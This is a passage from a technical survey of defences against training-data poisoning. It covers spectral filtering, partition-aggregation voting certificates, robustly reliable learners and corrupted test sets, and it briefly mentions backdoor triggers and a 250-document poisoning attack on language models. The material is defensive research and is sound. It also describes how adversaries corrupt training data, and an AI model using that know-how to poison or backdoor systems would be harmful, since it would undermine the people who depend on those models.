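None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tested could evade these detectors, so testing only those attacks would have made the detectors look safe. Stronger regularisation sometimes made the model more vulnerable to poisoning, because the model was less able to fit the few poisoned examples without changing its other predictions.

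### Robust estimation in high dimensions

A filter that measures distance from a centre needs a centre that the adversary cannot move far. In one dimension the median works well, since its breakdown point is one half. Taking the median of each coordinate separately extends this to many dimensions, but the error grows with the number of dimensions.

Suppose that inputs have p = 10,000 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. An adversary replaces a random tenth of the points with copies of the point whose coordinates all equal 1. In each coordinate, the median moves to the 55.6th percentile of the clean data, which is 0.14 above the true centre. Because this happens in every coordinate, the coordinate-wise median lies 0.14 × √10,000, or 14, from the true centre. A filter that removes points far from the centre would not single out the planted points, because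 they lie 100 from the true centre, about as far as typical clean points.

An adversary who controls a tenth of the data can make two normal distributions with centres 0.28 apart look the same. By the two-target argument, no method can then guarantee an error below 0.14. This limit is the same in 10,000 dimensions as in one, but the coordinatewise median's worst-case error in 10,000 dimensions is 100 times the limit.

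Spectral filtering, which Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced in 2016, comes close to the limit in a reasonable computing time. It relies on the fact that a small group of points can move the mean far in some direction only by increasing the variance in that direction. In the example, the variance along the diagonal from the origin to the planted point is about 900 instead of 1. The method repeats these steps:

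1. Compute the mean of the remaining points and the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is no more than clean data would produce, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, remove points with a probability that grows with their squared distance from the mean in that direction. When the excess variance is large, poisoned points account for most of it, so on average the method removes more poisoned points than clean ones.

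Suppose the method stops once no direction has a variance above 1.2. If a tenth of the remaining data are poisoned and their mean lies a distance a from the clean centre, the variance in that direction is at least 0.9 + 0.09a². This limits a to about 1.8 and the shift in the overall mean to about 0.18, whatever the number of dimensions. The calculation ignores the few clean points that the method removes.

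Using this filter requires knowing how much clean data vary. If honest inputs had a variance of 100 in some direction, the filter would start removing them. It also requires many examples, because a small clean sample will by chance vary too much in some direction. In 10,000 dimensions, keeping the clean sample's variance below 1.2 in every direction takes about 1.1 million points. A later method called Sever extends the idea from estimating a mean to training a model by applying it to the gradients of the training examples. These guarantees concern the estimate or the model as a whole, so an adversary who targets one particular input may still succeed.

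### Votes among separately trained models

Partition aggregation protects individual predictions by splitting the training set into k separate parts, training one model on each and taking a vote (Levine and Feizi, 2020, *Deep Partition Aggregation*). It is a practical relative of the block-voting method that gives the dη bound for targeted attacks.

Suppose 50 models vote 38 to 12 that an email is legitimate. Each planted example lands in one part of the training data, so it can change only one model's vote. Twelve planted examples can at worst reduce the result to 26 to 24, which leaves the prediction unchanged, but a thirteenth could produce a tie. In general, a prediction withstands insertions or deletions up to half the winner's lead, rounded down, or one fewer if that many would produce a tie and ties go to the other class. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion from one part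 and an insertion into another, so a certificate of 12 covers only six altered examples.

The proof makes no assumption about the data distribution or the type of model, but it restricts how the developer trains. An example's part must depend only on that example, or inserting one example could move others into different parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. Each model must also be a fixed function of the examples in its part, so they sort the examples and fix the random seed.

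The drawback is that each of the 50 models trains on only a fiftieth of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a certified and correct prediction.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
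| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |

No certificate can exceed k/2, so a large certificate requires many parts. On MNIST, where a few dozen images are enough to train a useful model, the vote withstands changes equal to 0.8 per cent of the training set. On CIFAR-10, it withstands only 0.02 per cent. Its accuracy there is 70.2 per cent, far below the 94.6 per cent that Tao and colleagues reached by training a different network in the ordinary way.

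If the adversary can only flip labels, every model can learn visual features from all the images and take only the labels from its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, the vote on CIFAR-10 reaches 89.0 per cent accuracy, and its predictions on half of the test images withstand 392 flipped labels. For the digits 1 and 7, a specialised version certifies 95.5 per cent of test images against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. It can tolerate so many flips because the unlabelled images already fall into two clusters, as in the benign overfitting result of Frei and colleagues. These certificates do not cover an adversary who alters the images.

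The vote can also protect against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this requires the trigger to have no effect on a model trained on clean data, because the certificate for a triggered input guarantees only that poisoning did not change the prediction. Certifying predictions is also harder when there are more poisoned examples. To certify them against 250 planted documents, the number that worked in attacks on language models, a developer would need at least 500 models, each trained on a five-hundredth of the text.

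*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by cutting the data into smaller parts and giving each part to several models, so each model still trains on a substantial share of the data. A planted example can now affect several models, but some of them may already be voting for the wrong class, and the adversary gains nothing by corrupting those.

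*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes at least m clean examples, a training set of n examples can withstand only on the order of n/m poisoned ones. Partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner available would then be optimal up to a constant factor, because it can split the data into about n/m parts, each large enough to train an accurate model, and the adversary must change about half of the votes. The conjecture is also consistent with the dη rate for targeted attacks, where m is about d/ε and the tolerable corruption rate, 1/m, is therefore about ε/d. If the conjecture holds, developers can obtain much larger certificates only by finding learners that need less data.

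### Certificates of correctness

Partition aggregation certifies that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can be wrong. If 38 of 50 models trained on clean data make the same mistake, the method certifies the wrong label as stable. Balcan and colleagues' robustly reliable learners instead certify that a prediction is correct. For each input, the learner returns a label and a number b. The label is correct if the true rule belongs to the hypothesis class and the adversary has planted at most b examples. The learner abstains where no such guarantee is possible.

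To compute b, the learner finds the fewest training errors made by any hypothesis that predicts the opposite label at x, and subtracts one. Suppose that inputs lie between 0 and 1, that each rule in the class labels everything above some threshold positive, and that the true threshold is 0.5. There are 1,000 evenly spread training examples. A rule that labels 0.52 negative must have its threshold above 0.52, so it misclassifies the 20 or so examples between 0.5 and 0.52. If the adversary planted at most 19 examples, the true rule makes at most 19 training errors, so it cannot label 0.52 negative. The learner therefore certifies "positive" with b = 19 at 0.52, and with b = 399 at 0.9.

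The guarantee can fail if the true labels don't follow a rule in the assumed class. Suppose the true labels between 0.90 and 0.91 are negative, which no threshold rule allows. Any threshold rule that labels 0.905 negative makes about 400 errors, so the learner wrongly certifies "positive" there with b = 399. The learner cannot detect the mistake from the data, because the best threshold rule makes ten training errors, as it would if an adversary had planted ten examples.

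A larger class makes this assumption safer but the certificates weaker. If two hypotheses both fit the training data perfectly and disagree at x, the learner must abstain there. A class that can fit any labels, as large neural networks can, always contains two such hypotheses for a new input. Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, solve this problem with a measure of complexity. Given x and a budget b, their learner returns a label and two levels of complexity:

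- c_low is the complexity of some hypothesis that gives x this label and makes at most b training errors.
- Every hypothesis that gives x another label and makes at most b training errors has a complexity of at least c_high.

The label is correct if the adversary planted at most b examples and the true rule's complexity is below c_high. The learner abstains when c_high is no greater than c_low.

For example, let the class contain every rule on the interval from 0 to 1, and let complexity be the number of places where the label switches. The true rule has four switches, which divide 1,000 training examples into five groups of 200, and b is 10. In the middle of a group, a rule that mislabels x needs two extra switches around it, so c_high is 6. Within ten examples of a switch, a rule can mislabel x by moving that switch past it, which adds at most ten training errors and no complexity, so the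 learner abstains. If we know that the true rule has at most four switches, we can rely on the prediction for about 92 per cent of inputs. Blum and Saless prove that this region does not shrink whichever ten examples the adversary adds, and that no other learner with the same type of guarantee can certify a larger one.

The developer has to supply both b and the limit on complexity, and cannot confirm either from the training data. The general method is also slow, because it has to search for a new hypothesis at every test input. Blum and Saless give faster algorithms for certain measures of complexity, including the number of switches.

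### When the held-out data may be corrupt

If an adversary corrupts a share η of a model's held-out test examples, and the model does not depend on those examples, the measured error is wrong by at most η, apart from sampling error. With η at 2 per cent, a measured error of 5 per cent means a true error between 3 and 7 per cent. This may be good enough for judging one model, but a developer could rank two models in the wrong order if their measured errors are less than 4 points apart.

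Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole dataset before the learner splits it, so it can hide information about the held-out examples in the training examples. The model may then depend on the held-out data even if the learner never trains on them. Blanc and colleagues show that a standard way of making a learner more reliable fails for this reason.

Suppose that a learner fails completely 5 per cent of the time. On clean data, a developer can train it on ten separate groups of examples and keep the hypothesis with the lowest error on a held-out set. All ten attempts fail only about once in ten trillion times. Blanc and colleagues construct a case in which this method does not help at all under nasty noise:

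1. The true rule gives every input the same label, and the learner only has to find out which label it is. It takes the majority label in its training data, and 95 per cent of the time it predicts that label everywhere.
2. In the other 5 per cent of cases, the learner looks for a special type of input that contains a list of ordinary inputs. It predicts the majority label for inputs on the list and the opposite label for all others.
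3. Special inputs never occur in clean data. The adversary lists every input in the dataset, including the held-out ones, and replaces some examples with copies of a special input that contains this list. It gives the copies the correct label.
4. Nearly every group now contains a copy. The bad hypotheses are right on every held-out example, but the dataset covers at most 1 per cent of possible inputs, and they are wrong on the rest.

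All ten hypotheses get a perfect score, so the developer can only pick one at random and has a 5 per cent chance of a 99 per cent error rate. Training more hypotheses or holding out more data does not reduce this chance, and neither does checking the labels, because they are all correct.

Blanc and colleagues repair the method by using all the hypotheses instead of trying to pick the best one. They shuffle the dataset, divide it into k groups and train a hypothesis on each. For every new input, they draw one of the k hypotheses at random and use its prediction, so the error is the average error of all k. In the example, this average is almost always close to 5 per cent, whereas the original method had a small chance of failing completely.

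The shuffle ensures that the original clean examples in different groups are independent, and that the number of corruptions in each group varies as it would if the adversary had attacked a single group. The adversary can still coordinate its corruptions across groups, so the hypotheses are not independent. Even so, it has only an extremely small chance of raising the average error well above 5 per cent. Blanc and colleagues prove that if the chance were larger, a random group from the cases with such high error would look almost like an ordinary sample. The adversary could then use the same corruptions on a single sample to push the original learner's expected error above 5 per cent, which the original guarantee rules out.

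This repair needs a lot of data. With the constants in the proof, it takes about 9,500 groups to keep the error within 5 points of the original learner's average with 99 per cent confidence. A developer who can collect a small trusted test set after training, from a source that the adversary can neither predict nor control, can avoid the problem with less data.

### The price on clean data

Most of these defences lower accuracy when there is no attack. RONI rejected about 3 per cent of ordinary emails, and the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes recognised fell from 97 to 95 per cent. The share of spam it caught rose from 80 to 87 per cent, probably because training on some ordinary emails harms the filter's performance. Partition aggregation and adversarial training reduce accuracy much more on CIFAR-10.

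Antidote, the robust network monitor that Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues introduced in 2009, shows that robustness can require little sacrifice. The original monitor measures variation in traffic by the variance, which an attacker can inflate with junk traffic. According to Nelson, junk that raised average traffic by 10 per cent increased the share of attacks that the original monitor missed from 3.7 to 28 per cent. If the attacker could observe the whole network instead of one link, the share rose to 38 per cent.

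Antidote replaces the variance with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the data from their median. For the ten measurements 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7, the MAD is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.1. If an adversary replaces the 7 with 1,000, the MAD is still 1, but the standard deviation rises to 299. Antidote also uses medians to set its alarm threshold, because the usual formula assumes normally distributed data and would have caused too many false alarms.

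Antidote matched the original monitor on unpoisoned traffic and also detected attacks on traffic between Chicago and Los Angeles, which the original largely missed. The MAD needs about 2.7 times as many measurements as the standard deviation for the same precision on normally distributed data, but this matters little when a single week supplies 2,016 measurements of every link. Antidote learns from all of these measurements, whereas partition aggregation trains each model on only a small part of the data. However, the evidence that Antidote resists poisoning comes from experiments with particular attacks, and Antidote provides no certificate for its alarms.
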